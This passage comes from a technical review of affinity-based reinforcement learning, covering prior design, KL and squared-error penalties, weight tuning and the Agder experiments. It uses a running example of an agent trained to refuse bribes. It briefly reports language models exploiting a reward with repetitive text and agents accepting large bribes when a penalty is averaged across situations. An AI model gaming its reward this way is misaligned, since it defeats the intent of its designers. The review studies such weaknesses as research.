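The third step also makes the order of the options matter. If options 1 and 3 are equally gentle, option 1 gets 0.6 and option 3 gets 0.2. If the game draws changes of −1, 0 and +1 with equal chances, two or more options advance a given trait in about 26% of scenes. Splitting the preference, so that both gentle options get 0.4, would remove this bias. An agent with several traits needs one such rule per trait, and the designer must also decide what to do when the rules for gentleness and discipline favour different options.

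A programmer can write such a rule only if the agent's observations include the information the rule uses. In *Fog of Love*, every option comes with a number for gentleness. Outside the game, someone would first have to build a way to measure gentleness.

### A prior learned from part of the state

The designer of a learned prior chooses the training tasks and which of the agent's inputs the prior may use. Training then sets the prior's probabilities.

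The prior must lack some of the policy's inputs. If it had all of them, the best prior would be a copy of the policy, and it would no longer favour one behaviour over another. Without one of those inputs, the prior has to use the same probabilities for all of that input's values. The average KL divergence is lowest when these are the policy's probabilities averaged over the hidden values. Suppose the officer accepts small bribes with probability 0.1 and large ones with probability 0.7, and both are equally common. If the prior's inputs don't include the size of the bribe, its probability of acceptance is 0.4, and the penalty moves the officer towards 0.4 in both cases. Averaging doesn't change behaviour that is the same for every value of the hidden input, so the result is a general habit.

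In this example, though, the habit is taking bribes 40% of the time, and averaging makes conduct more uniform without improving it. Galashov and colleagues point out that a prior trained alongside the policy is not biased in advance towards any particular behaviour. A designer who wants an honest prior has to train it on honest conduct and then stop updating it.

A prior's inputs determine which habit it learns. Tirumala and colleagues trained priors for a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a box and two targets, then let each prior control the robot on its own. A prior that received only information about the robot's own joints and movements made it walk aimlessly. One that also received the box's position made the robot push the box around, and one that received the targets' positions instead of the box's made it walk towards the targets.

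The mathematical form of the prior also matters. Tirumala and colleagues describe an agent that should go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that isn't part of the prior's input. A prior shaped like a single bell curve has to cover both actions, so it centres on 0, which is never the right action. A prior that can have two peaks avoids this.

Both groups tested whether such priors help with new tasks. Galashov and colleagues used priors from simpler tasks while a robot learned to move a box to one target and then walk to another. The robot learned faster, and the gain was larger when the earlier task resembled the new one. Tirumala and colleagues trained priors on visiting targets in sequences, some more common than others, and then rewarded one particular sequence. Acting alone on the new task, a prior with memory received an average reward of 82.0, compared with 33.9 for one without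 memory. Agents also learned faster with the memory prior. However, the researchers had chosen a sequence that was likely in training, and the agents started from the prior's network weights as well as being pulled towards it.

Priors sometimes hindered the agent. When the task was to push two boxes together, the simplest learned prior slowed the agent down, and the researchers traced this to a few badly trained priors. In another task, a robot had to jump over gaps of varying width. A robot with movement skills frozen from an earlier task ended up doing worse than one that could depart from those skills. The second robot learned to jump gaps of every width.

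These experiments mostly measure how quickly an agent learns, and a habit speeds up learning when it happens to suit the new reward. An honest officer has to keep refusing even when the reward favours accepting, and neither group tested whether a habit lasts under a reward that opposes it.

### An instruction to a language model

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) let people specify the prior in ordinary sentences. They tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players have a limited supply of hints, and each hint points out the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. A pair can agree that a colour hint means "play these cards", or that a number hint does, and either convention works if both players follow it.

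One instruction told the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had just pointed out, and otherwise to give colour hints. For each possible last move by the partner and each action the agent could take, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether the agent should take that action. In their main version, the prior π0 made each approved action e (about 2.7) times as probable as each rejected one. During training they added λ · ln π0(a) to the estimated value of each action, and the agent normally took the action with the highest total.

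With their settings, a rejected action had a handicap of 0.15 points at the start of training and less than 0.01 by the end. Each card played in Hanabi is worth one point, and a perfect score is 25. This small handicap was enough to make the instructed agents rely heavily on the hints they were supposed to use, because the two conventions are about equally good. Playing with copies of themselves, the agents scored 23.78 with the colour instruction, 23.92 with the number instruction and 23.96 with no instruction. An instruction to refuse a profitable bribe would have to overcome the reward for taking it, so the Hanabi results provide little evidence that it would work.

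Ten people then played one game with each of three agents: one with no instruction, one with an instruction they had not seen, and one with an instruction they had read.

| Partner | Mean score (± standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, player not told | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, player told | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

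People did well once they knew the agents' convention, but instructing the agents did not by itself make them better partners. The prior helped by producing an agent that people could describe in a sentence or two. No group in the trial read a description of the uninstructed agent, so the trial can't show how much one would have helped.

The core of this prior is a sentence that anyone could write, but someone also has to put the agent's situation and actions into words. Hu and Sadigh note that this is hard for actions such as the joint angles of a robot arm. In Hanabi, the language model saved little work, because its answers to the final instructions matched a simple hand-written rule on every question. A language model would be more useful for an instruction like "be gentle", which is difficult to turn into a rule, but its answers would then be hard to check.

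### Records of what people did

A designer can *clone* human behaviour by training a network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. The predicted probabilities become the prior. Hu and Sadigh describe such priors as critical to mastering the games StarCraft and Diplomacy, and note that the approach needs plenty of good data.

The people in the records determine this prior, usually without knowing it. A cloned prior can capture conduct that nobody could write down as a rule, such as how much room drivers leave for a cyclist on a wet road, but it also captures people's faults. If officers took a quarter of the bribes they were offered, the prior probability of accepting a bribe is 0.25. Missing information causes the same averaging as in a learned prior. If officers were lenient towards sick applicants but the records don't mention illness, the clone will be slightly lenient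 towards everybody. In situations that the records barely cover, the clone's probabilities are guesses.

Ghasemi and Crowley accept that exemplars will be imperfect. They suggest using human demonstrations or curated records to give the agent rough moral direction, and letting it refine its conduct through interaction with others. To curate the records, someone would have to identify and remove, for instance, the cases where an officer took a bribe.

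### Competence at the task

Ghasemi and Crowley also say that a virtue prior doesn't need to be able to do the task. The agent learns the task from the reward, and the prior influences how the agent does it.

In Hu and Sadigh's smaller experiment, for example, five balls are worth +1 or −1 each. One player sees the values and calls out numbers, and a blindfolded partner picks a ball or ends the game. The instruction was to select the number called. The language model behind the prior couldn't work out when to quit, and its prompt contained only the latest number, so it couldn't detect a repeated call. Yet in all ten training runs, the agent followed the prior's convention of picking the ball its partner named, and learned from the reward to quit when the partner repeated a number.

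A prior that contains no information about the task can still interfere with it, though. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over M actions and the task requires one of them, the KL penalty is β · ln M each time the agent reliably picks the right one, or 1.1β with three actions and 3.0β with twenty. A heavy penalty will therefore make the agent act more randomly in decisions that have nothing to do with virtue. Ghasemi and Crowley propose penalising only designated parts of the action space, and the *Fog of Love* rule does something similar when it returns no preference.

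### What a zero probability means

The formula for π* multiplies by the prior, so a KL prior that gives an action zero probability forbids it outright. Tirumala and colleagues note that, as a result, during learning the agent never tries courses of action that the prior rules out.

That is right for a deliberate prohibition and harmful for an accidental one. Suppose a designer estimates the officer's prior by counting actions in a thousand recorded inspections, in which no officer called a doctor. The prior for that action is then zero, so the agent can never learn to call one, even for an applicant who has collapsed. The usual remedy is to give every permitted action a small minimum probability. This has a drawback that depends on the size of the minimum, as the table shows for an action that competes with one alternative.

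| Prior probability of the action | Extra reward at which the agent takes it half the time (β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0 | no amount is enough |

Each further factor of ten adds about 2.3. A very small minimum therefore allows rare actions in emergencies, but a large enough bribe will also still succeed.

With the squared-error penalty used in the Agder papers, a prior of zero pulls an action's probability towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. For example, an officer with a prior of zero for accepting a bribe ends up accepting 10% of the time when the bribe is 1 and λ = 5. Prohibiting an action therefore still requires a filter.

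### Who decides which conduct is virtuous

Vishwanath and colleagues take no position on whether right and wrong are universal. They assume that people in a given setting can often agree that one choice is better than another, and they accept that an AI system's makers will sometimes be mistaken. Vishwanath and Omlin draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to particular social practices. Chess calls for analytic skill and competitive intensity, while health care calls for compassion. An agent can't reflect on whether its virtues suit the practice it works in, so Vishwanath and Omlin make its engineers responsible for that.

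The responsibility matters because the method promotes whatever character the designer writes down. Their own game draws trait goals at random, and the goals can be negative. One example player has a gentleness goal of −3, so the rule would favour the less gentle options for that player.

Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that Aristotle based his list of virtues on the Athenian aristocracy and did not apply it to women or slaves. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that designers also look to Confucian role obligations, the Daoist preference for minimal and reversible intervention, and Persian ethical traditions. They want the value choices in benchmarks stated openly, because communities interpret ideas such as dignity differently. A hand-written prior makes that easier, since the people it affects can read "0.1 for accepting a bribe" and object before training starts. They can't read the weights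 of a cloned network this way, so its designer has to show them how it behaves.

### Checks to make before training

A prior is itself a policy, so a designer can examine it and run it before any agent trains with it.

1. Work through several states by hand, including some where no option fits and some where two do, and compare the results with the program's output. The published *Fog of Love* rule shows the need for this, because it compares positive goals with a variable that the pseudocode never defines (presumably the trait's current value).
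2. Confirm that the probabilities of the available actions add up to one in every state. Look for zeros, and decide whether each one is a prohibition or an accident.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of an instruction, and see whether the probabilities move. Hu and Sadigh labelled card positions with letters because numbered positions might have confused the language model about the numbers on the cards.
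4. Compare the prior with hand-written answers in many states, and look at where the errors fall. With a simpler colour instruction, GPT-3.5 got 113 of 3,852 questions wrong, and 109 of those errors came after a number hint.
5. Let the prior act alone and watch it. A low score is acceptable if the prior was never meant to do the task, but harmful conduct is not.
6. Collect examples of clearly good conduct and find the ones to which the prior gives little probability. Tirumala and colleagues plotted the divergence between a simulated humanoid and its prior, and it jumped whenever the humanoid had to turn towards a new target. Jumps during good conduct show where the prior needs more information or different numbers.
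7. Use the formula for π* to calculate what the agent would do under the largest temptation it is likely to meet in training. If the officer's prior would lead it to accept 69% of bribes of 3, it is cheaper to find this out now.
8. If short training runs are affordable, corrupt part of the prior on purpose. Hu and Sadigh reversed a random share of the language model's answers, and up to 10–15% the resulting agents still played well with agents trained on the intact prior. A prior that has to work against the reward may tolerate less.

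## Choosing the penalty and setting its weight

A designer who has a prior still has to decide how to measure departures from it and how heavily to penalise them. The right weight depends on the measure, since a weight of 2 is strict for one measure and lenient for another. It also depends on the size of the rewards, so a weight copied from another task can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Three penalties on the same bribe

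The squared-error penalty in the Agder papers is

L = (1/M) · Σ (π(a) − π0(a))²

where M is the number of actions. Let p be the officer's probability of accepting a bribe and Δr the extra reward for accepting. With two actions and a prior of 0.1, L is (p − 0.1)². The objective p·Δr − λ(p − 0.1)² is highest at

p = 0.1 + Δr/(2λ)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The KL divergence comes in two versions because it isn't symmetric. KL(π‖π0) is the version in all the examples so far. KL(π0‖π) swaps the two distributions, so it averages the log ratio using the prior's probabilities instead of the policy's. Papers on language models call these reverse and forward KL. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best policy under each when the reward is 0 or 1, which fits the officer. For KL(π0‖π) and a prior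 probability q, it is

p = ( 1 − β + √( (β − 1)² + 4βq ) ) / 2

The table gives the officer's probability of accepting a bribe of 1 under each penalty.

| Weight (λ or β) | Squared error | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.155 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.232 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.451 | 0.585 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.858 | 0.782 |

For small bribes and this prior, a squared-error weight of about 5.6 has the same effect as a KL weight of 1.

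That conversion changes with the number of actions, because the squared error is divided by M. Suppose the officer has eight actions. Accepting has a prior probability of 0.1, and the other seven actions earn nothing and share the remaining 0.9 equally. At λ = 5, the officer accepts with probability 0.80 instead of 0.20. Under KL(π‖π0) with β = 1, the probability stays at 0.232 however many actions share the 0.9. A designer who adds actions to a game and keeps the old λ therefore weakens the disposition by accident.

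Of the three penalties, only KL(π‖π0) forbids an action that has a prior probability of zero. Under KL(π0‖π), such an action contributes nothing to the sum, so it is penalised only for the probability it takes from other actions. If the prior probability of accepting is zero, the officer refuses every bribe up to β and accepts a larger one with probability 1 − β/Δr. At β = 1, the officer therefore accepts a bribe of 3 with probability two thirds, even though the designer may have meant the zero prior as a prohibition.

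### The weight as a price

The weight determines how large a bribe it takes to make the officer act dishonestly. This table shows the bribe size, as a multiple of the weight, at which the officer accepts with a given probability.

| Probability of accepting | Squared error (× λ) | KL(π‖π0) (× β) | KL(π0‖π) (× β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 4.39 | 8.89 |
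| 0.99 | 1.78 | 6.79 | 89.90 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies language models that collapse onto a single way of solving problems, gives the general formula for the KL(π‖π0) column. To raise an action's probability from q under the prior to 1 − ε, the extra reward must be at least β · ln[ (1 − q)(1 − ε) / (qε) ]. For the officer, a probability of 0.99 requires an extra reward of at least β · ln(9 × 99), or 6.79β.

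The results in the bottom row differ so much because KL(π‖π0) has a maximum. An officer who takes every bribe is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the prior, so the penalty can never exceed 2.3β, and a large bribe outweighs it. Under KL(π0‖π), the penalty grows without bound as the officer's probability of refusing approaches zero, because the prior refuses 90% of the time. With a bribe of 10 and β = 1, the officer still refuses about 9% of the time under KL(π0‖π), but only about once in 2,400 bribes under KL(π‖π0).

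*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the prior gives every action some probability, the best policy under a KL(π‖π0) penalty also gives every action some probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto one action. The proof is correct, but those probabilities can be very small, and a policy that refuses only one time in 2,400 has collapsed for most practical purposes.

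The penalties are multiples of the weight β, so β has to grow in proportion to the rewards. For the officer retrained with a bribe of 3, raising β from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of accepting it from 0.691 to 0.232.

Standardising the reward is one way to make penalty weights comparable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a network to predict which texts people prefer and used its output as the reward. They scaled that output to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the starting model.

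The discount factor can also change the scale of the critic's long-run return estimate, which a penalty in the actor's loss is weighed against. In an endless task with a reward of 1 per step, the return is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Maree and Omlin used λ = 2 and γ = 0.95 and tuned their settings one at a time. This takes fewer runs than tuning them together, but it can miss interactions such as a change in γ requiring a new λ.

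For actions on a continuous scale, such as a car's speed, the strength of the penalty depends on the spread of the prior as well as on β, so a designer who chooses a vague prior also weakens the penalty, whatever the value of β. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves the case where the prior is built from bell curves and the reward falls with the squared distance from some target. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 50 km/h with standard deviation σ, and the reward is minus the squared distance from 60 km/h, then under KL(π‖π0) the policy's average speed moves from 50 towards 60 by the fraction σ²/(σ² + β/2). With β = 50, the car averages 50.4 km/h if σ is 1, 55 if σ is 5 and 58 if σ is 10.

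A prior can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test with priors whose average action earned 60% of the best possible performance. The researchers kept this average fixed and reduced the spread of actions around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the training updates exploded, and returns fell or stopped improving. A designer who wants precise behaviour is therefore safer with a moderate spread and a larger β.

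### Which divergence the training code minimises

Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about which direction of KL works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that KL(π‖π0) worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because KL(π0‖π) kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that KL(π0‖π) was clearly better. The prior in that paper was a rough heuristic derived from the current policy, and KL(π‖π0) made the model imitate it too strictly.

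*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested how well models keep mathematical skill while they learn to chat. On a scale where 100 means full retention and 0 is the result without a penalty, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73 with KL(π0‖π) and 26 with KL(π‖π0). On a 4-billion-parameter model, KL(π‖π0) did far worse than no penalty.

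These studies measured skills rather than character, so they give little evidence about which penalty would better keep an officer honest. Their results are consistent with the price table. KL(π0‖π) helps prevent the complete loss of behaviour that is common under the prior, as happens when a model forgets mathematics. KL(π‖π0) is better at suppressing behaviour that is very rare under the prior. For an agent that should mostly refuse bribes, either property could matter more, depending on whether the designer expects many small bribes or a few very large ones.

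A developer may also be using a different direction of the KL divergence from the one intended. A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and computing the KL exactly requires the probability of every token in that vocabulary. Training code therefore often estimates the KL from the chosen token alone. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compare the common estimators and show that an estimator can give the right value for the intended divergence while its gradient, which determines how the policy changes, is that of a different divergence.

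Let ℓ be ln(π/π0) for the chosen action. For a bribe of 1 and β = 1, the right-hand column shows where the officer would end up if the developer put the estimator directly into the loss and trained on fresh samples.

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1: ℓ | KL(π‖π0) | zero | 1 |
| K2: ℓ²/2 | a different quantity | that of KL(π‖π0) | 0.232 |
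| K3: e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | KL(π‖π0) | that of KL(π0‖π) | 0.316 |

The officer takes every bribe when K1 is in the loss, even though the logged penalty is correct. K1 works when the designer subtracts it from the reward instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, uses K3. Zhang and Ba propose corrected estimators whose value and gradient are both right. If there are only a few actions, the designer can avoid the problem by calculating the full sum over them.

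### Charging for each situation or for the average

A penalty can compare the policy with the prior in each state and average the results, or it can compare the policy's average over many states with the prior. Suppose 10% of the bribes are large, and the officer takes all of those and refuses the rest. Its average probability of refusing is 0.9, the same as the prior's, so a penalty on the average is zero. The squared error in each state is 0.01 for the small bribes and 0.81 for the large ones, which averages to 0.09.

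Training makes use of this freedom. Let the small bribes be worth 1 and the large ones 3, with λ = 5.

| Squared-error penalty on | Small bribes accepted | Large bribes accepted | All bribes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| The average over states | 11% | 100% | 20% |

With the averaged penalty, the overall rate is slightly lower, but anyone with enough money can bribe the officer. The overall rate does not show this, so a designer has to look at the large bribes separately.

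Averaging across states suits goals that concern a total. A delivery van that should turn right more often than left over a day doesn't need a fixed mix of turns at each junction, and a per-state penalty would penalise it for going straight on a straight road. A disposition to refuse bribes has to hold for each bribe, so it needs a per-state penalty. Tirumala and colleagues calculate their KL penalty at every step, though even a per-state penalty counts only the states the agent visits.

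Maree and Omlin don't say whether their results came from the per-state penalty in their equations or the averaged one that their pseudocode seems to describe, and their paper doesn't link to any code.

The results don't settle which version was used either. The agent had a prior of 0 for left turns, 0.6 for going straight and 0.4 for right turns, and it never turned left. An average of zero left turns requires zero left turns in every state, so both versions impose the same requirement on left turns. The agent also drove only straight ahead when its destination lay in front of it. The averaged penalty doesn't penalise this as long as the other trips contain enough right turns. The per-state penalty is about 0.21 per step at λ = 2, which the reward for arriving sooner could well outweigh. Anyone who reuses the method with a prior other than zero should check the code, because the two versions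 can then produce agents with quite different dispositions.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) involves a similar choice. It keeps a language model's output close to that of a model with a low risk of copying protected text. A fixed limit on the divergence at each step is wasteful because the two models already agree at many steps. The method therefore lets unused allowance build up for later steps, within a limit for the whole text. This makes sense when only the total matters, but it would let an officer who had refused many small bribes use the saved allowance to accept a large one.

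### Finding a weight by trying several

Designers usually set a weight by training agents with several values and comparing the results. The values should differ by constant factors, because the useful range may be narrow and its position unknown. With weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 for KL(π‖π0), the officer accepts a bribe of 1 with probabilities of 1.00, 0.76, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.11. Nearly all the change comes between 0.1 and 3, so the designer can try more values in that range.

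Borrowing a weight from another paper is risky. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings of the models were poor with a KL weight of 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used 0.1 for nearly all its applications and 0.01 for one. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched between 0.2 and 0.4 for a starting value. The weights that worked best, were used or were searched range from 0.01 to 0.4, a factor of forty, and all of them come from training language models.

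For each weight, the designer should measure the task reward and the disposition separately and plot one against the other. Training with several random seeds per weight shows how much of the difference between agents is due to chance. The designer can then choose from the agents on the Pareto front. Ghasemi and Crowley criticise early affinity-based work for leaving out this kind of comparison and for results that depend on the particular combination of λ and prior. Vishwanath and Omlin later varied the weight in *Fog of Love*, though.

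The same plot allows a fair comparison between penalties, which aren't equally strong when given the same weight. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* swept the weight for every penalty in a small test problem, selected the run for each penalty that ended closest to 96% correct answers, and compared how many different correct solutions each agent had kept.

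Persiani and Hellström's *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) is a good example of a sweep over the penalty's weight, α. They wanted an agent whose aim is easy for an onlooker to recognise. Their agent travels through simulated tunnels with patches of four colours. It gains a point for each cell of its own colour and loses 10 points if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the run. A simulated observer guesses from each move which colour the agent is after. The method adds to each move's value α times the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the right colour, which makes misleading moves less attractive. They tested each value of α on 200 tunnels.

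| α | Own-colour reward (share of maximum) | Tunnels completed | Observer's probability for the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 87% | 0.51 |

Most of the gain comes by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 adds only 0.03 to the observer's probability, while the share of failed tunnels rises from 5% to 13%. In some simpler layouts, a high α made the penalty override the goal it was meant to make visible. The agent kept so far from the other colour that it never crossed any cells of its own colour, although no obstacle was in the way.

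In Persiani and Hellström's table, even α = 0.1 raised the failures from about 2 tunnels in 200 to about 10, although they say that noticeable losses appear only at high weights. They applied the penalty to action values that the agent had already learned, so the agent had no chance to find a route that was both clear and safe. An agent that trains with the penalty might lose less. The legibility scores may be too high, because the penalty and the scores use the same observer and no people took part.

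### Fixing the divergence and adjusting the weight

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the prior, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the divergence and let the program adjust the weight:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

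new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the divergence is twice the target, e would be 1, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Tripling β takes at least 56 updates.

This lets the designer set the divergence instead of the weight. Suppose the target is 0.073 nats, the divergence of an officer who accepts with probability 0.232. With a bribe of 1, the weight settles at β = 1. If the designer retrains with a bribe of 3, the weight rises to 3 and the officer still accepts with probability 0.232. The penalty now acts as a cap on divergence, so a larger bribe no longer makes acceptance more likely. *ARES* (2025) likewise treats the KL penalty for language models as a budget, and raises or lowers the weight according to a running average of the measured divergence.

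However, the budget limits only the average divergence. If 90% of bribes are worth 1 and 10% are worth 10, a weight of 4 gives nearly the same average, 0.072 nats, but the officer accepts about 12% of the small bribes and 58% of the large ones. Most of the divergence comes from the large bribes, even though the KL penalty applies in each state. A designer who worries about large bribes can set a separate target for them, with its own weight.

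Adjusting the weight during training can also go wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which the adaptive weight started at 0.05 and the reward began to fall midway. The paper attributes the fall to the model having moved so far from its starting version that the penalty came to dominate the reward. This is more likely when the weight starts low and rises slowly. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* also used an adaptive weight, but still discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 because, in the researchers' experience, such models tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text.

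When a formula gives the policy for each weight, the designer can find the weight by bisection instead of adjusting it gradually. The program tries a value, checks whether the resulting divergence is above or below the budget, and halves the remaining range, repeating until the divergence is close to the budget. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* uses bisection to set a related parameter, which controls how strongly high rewards count in an update. The formula for π* allows the same search for β in small problems like the officer's.

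Some methods change the prior instead of the weight. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference model with a running average of the model's recent versions, and report better results in mathematics and in answering questions with a search engine. For a disposition this would be a mistake. If the officer's prior is updated to match its policy each time training settles, the weight controls only how quickly the officer becomes corrupt. The odds of accepting are multiplied by e every round, so the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.232, then to 0.451, 0.691 and 0.858.

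### Penalising only part of the behaviour

A single weight penalises every departure from the prior, including ones the designer doesn't care about. The weight can instead vary with the situation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) does this to shorten the reasoning of language models. Its method keeps the normal KL weight on the tokens that the reasoning depends on. Once a response exceeds its length limit, the method sets the weight to zero on redundant tokens and discourages them. In the officer example, β would be high when somebody offers a bribe and zero when the officer is deciding whether to heat the home.

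The designer can also split the divergence within a single decision and give each part its own weight. Suppose the officer can refuse a bribe politely or rudely. The KL divergence is then the sum of one part for how often the officer refuses and another for how it refuses, with the second part multiplied by the probability of refusing. That probability is the policy's in KL(π‖π0) and the prior's in KL(π0‖π).

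*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that penalises changes in the mixture of correct answers and leaves the total probability of answering correctly to the reward. In theory, the best policy then always answers correctly and keeps the prior's mixture of correct answers, whatever the penalty's weight. In the chat experiment, this method had the best combined score for mathematics and chat on all three model sizes, 1.4 to 2.4 points ahead of the next best. The weight still mattered in practice. Of the values 0.1, 1 and 10, the smallest preserved less mathematical ability and the largest held back learning to chat.

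An officer trained this way would need a reward that already favours refusing a bribe, with the prior shaping only how the officer refuses. If the reward favours taking the bribe, the designer instead needs to put a heavy weight on whether the officer refuses and little or no weight on how.

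## Published experiments with affinity-based reinforcement learning

The Agder group has published experiments in five settings: a small grid, an investment problem, a version of *Papers, Please*, pizza delivery in Manhattan, and *Fog of Love*. The group reports success in all five. Measuring how much the prior contributed to that success requires a comparison with agents trained without it, which not every experiment includes.

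### Turning right on a grid

In Maree and Omlin's first experiment, an agent starts on the edge of a 6×6 grid and has 50 steps to reach a randomly placed destination. At each step it turns left, goes straight or turns right, and its reward depends on its distance from the destination. The paper prints the distance itself as the reward, which would reward the agent for staying away, so a minus sign is presumably missing. The prior is 0 for left, 0.6 for straight and 0.4 for right, with λ = 2.

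When the destination lay to the left, the trained agent reached it by a series of right turns. Maree and Omlin then put two agents on the grid and gave one the mirror-image prior, 0.4 for left and 0 for right. With both destinations on the left, the agent with the mirror-image prior turned left while the other circled to the right.

An agent trained only on distance would have no reason to circle round, so the prior clearly affected these routes. Otherwise the evidence is thin. The paper gives seven drawings of example routes and one learning curve, but no count of how often the agents arrived and no comparison with an agent trained without the penalty. Because the prior contains a zero, the experiment also tests a prohibition rather than a preference. Testing a preference would mean checking whether the agent went straight and turned right in roughly the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, which the paper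 doesn't report.

### Five investors with the same reward

The investment experiment is easier to interpret because the best policy without a prior is known. In *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?* (Maree and Omlin, 2022), each agent divides 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month among savings, property, stocks, luxury items and extra mortgage payments. It does this over 334 months of real market history, and its reward is the change in its portfolio's value. Stocks grew fastest, so an agent that follows the reward alone should buy only stocks.

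Five agents shared this reward but had different priors, one for each of five personality traits. Bankers and other experts rated how well each kind of investment suits each trait, and the researchers turned the ratings into priors. The weight was λ = 2 for all five.

| Agent | Prior | Final portfolio (million kroner) | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | stocks 1.00 | 27.7 | 100% |
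| Openness | stocks 0.84, luxury 0.16 | 22.4 | 81% |
| Agreeableness | savings 0.44, stocks 0.36, mortgage 0.02 | 20.5 | 74% |
| Conscientiousness | mortgage 0.65, property 0.28, savings 0.07 | 18.8 | 68% |
| Neuroticism | savings 0.64, mortgage 0.24, stocks 0.12 | 16.4 | 59% |

(The agreeableness prior adds up to only 0.82. The ratings behind it imply 0.20 for the mortgage, so 0.02 is probably a misprint.)

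Four of the agents fell 19% to 41% short of the best possible portfolio. The reward they shared can't explain this shortfall, so the penalty did change what they learned. The extraversion agent doesn't show whether the penalty had an effect, because its prior was also the most profitable policy.

The conscientiousness agent bought property in the early years and paid off its mortgage in the second half, rather than splitting each payment in the proportions of its prior. If the penalty applied to each month separately, a month spent entirely on property would incur a squared error of 0.19. Yet Maree and Omlin report that the penalty term fell to about zero in training. Averaged over decades, the same purchases come close to the prior. It was unclear from the grid results whether the penalty compares the prior with each decision or with the agent's average behaviour, but the investment results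 suggest it is the average. The disposition the agents acquired therefore shaped their overall spending across a lifetime more than their choices in any one month.

An averaged penalty would also explain the result that surprised the researchers most. The agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings late in life, as financial advisers recommend, although neither the reward nor the prior includes risk. Suppose stocks grow by 8% a year and savings by 3%, and the agent has to put a fixed share of its money into savings at some point. Putting one krone into savings instead of stocks reduces the final value by 4.75 kroner with 25 years to go, but by only 0.05 with one year to go. The agent therefore does best by putting money into savings at the end, and it can learn this without any notion of caution. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov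 Models* gives a similar explanation, that the agents buy fast-growing assets early and make up their prescribed shares later.

### A schedule or a strategy

That paper tried to make the five investors' policies easier to inspect. It replaced each policy with a Markov model, which is a table of the probabilities of taking each action in a given state and of moving from one state to another. The states combined three levels of one market indicator, two levels of another and the 28 years from 1994 to 2021. Of the 168 possible states, 102 occurred. Given only the initial state, the models closely reproduced the agents' purchases, judging by the plots.

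The researchers varied how finely they divided each input and found that the age of the portfolio mattered more than the market indicators. They concluded that the agents should be more trustworthy on unseen data because market conditions have little influence on the agents.

This doesn't follow, because the agents trained on a single stretch of history. A portfolio always reached ten years old at the start of 2004, so its age also identified the date. An agent that had memorised when to buy property would depend on age in the same way. None of the investment papers describes a held-out test period, such as training up to 2012 and investing from then on, or tests the agents on another country's markets.

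In *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, Maree and Omlin (2022) added an agent for each of four customers to divide that customer's money among the five investors. Each agent's prior was its customer's personality profile, estimated from spending records, and λ was 5. Maree and Omlin compared each agent with a fixed mixture of the investors, weighted by the customer's profile.

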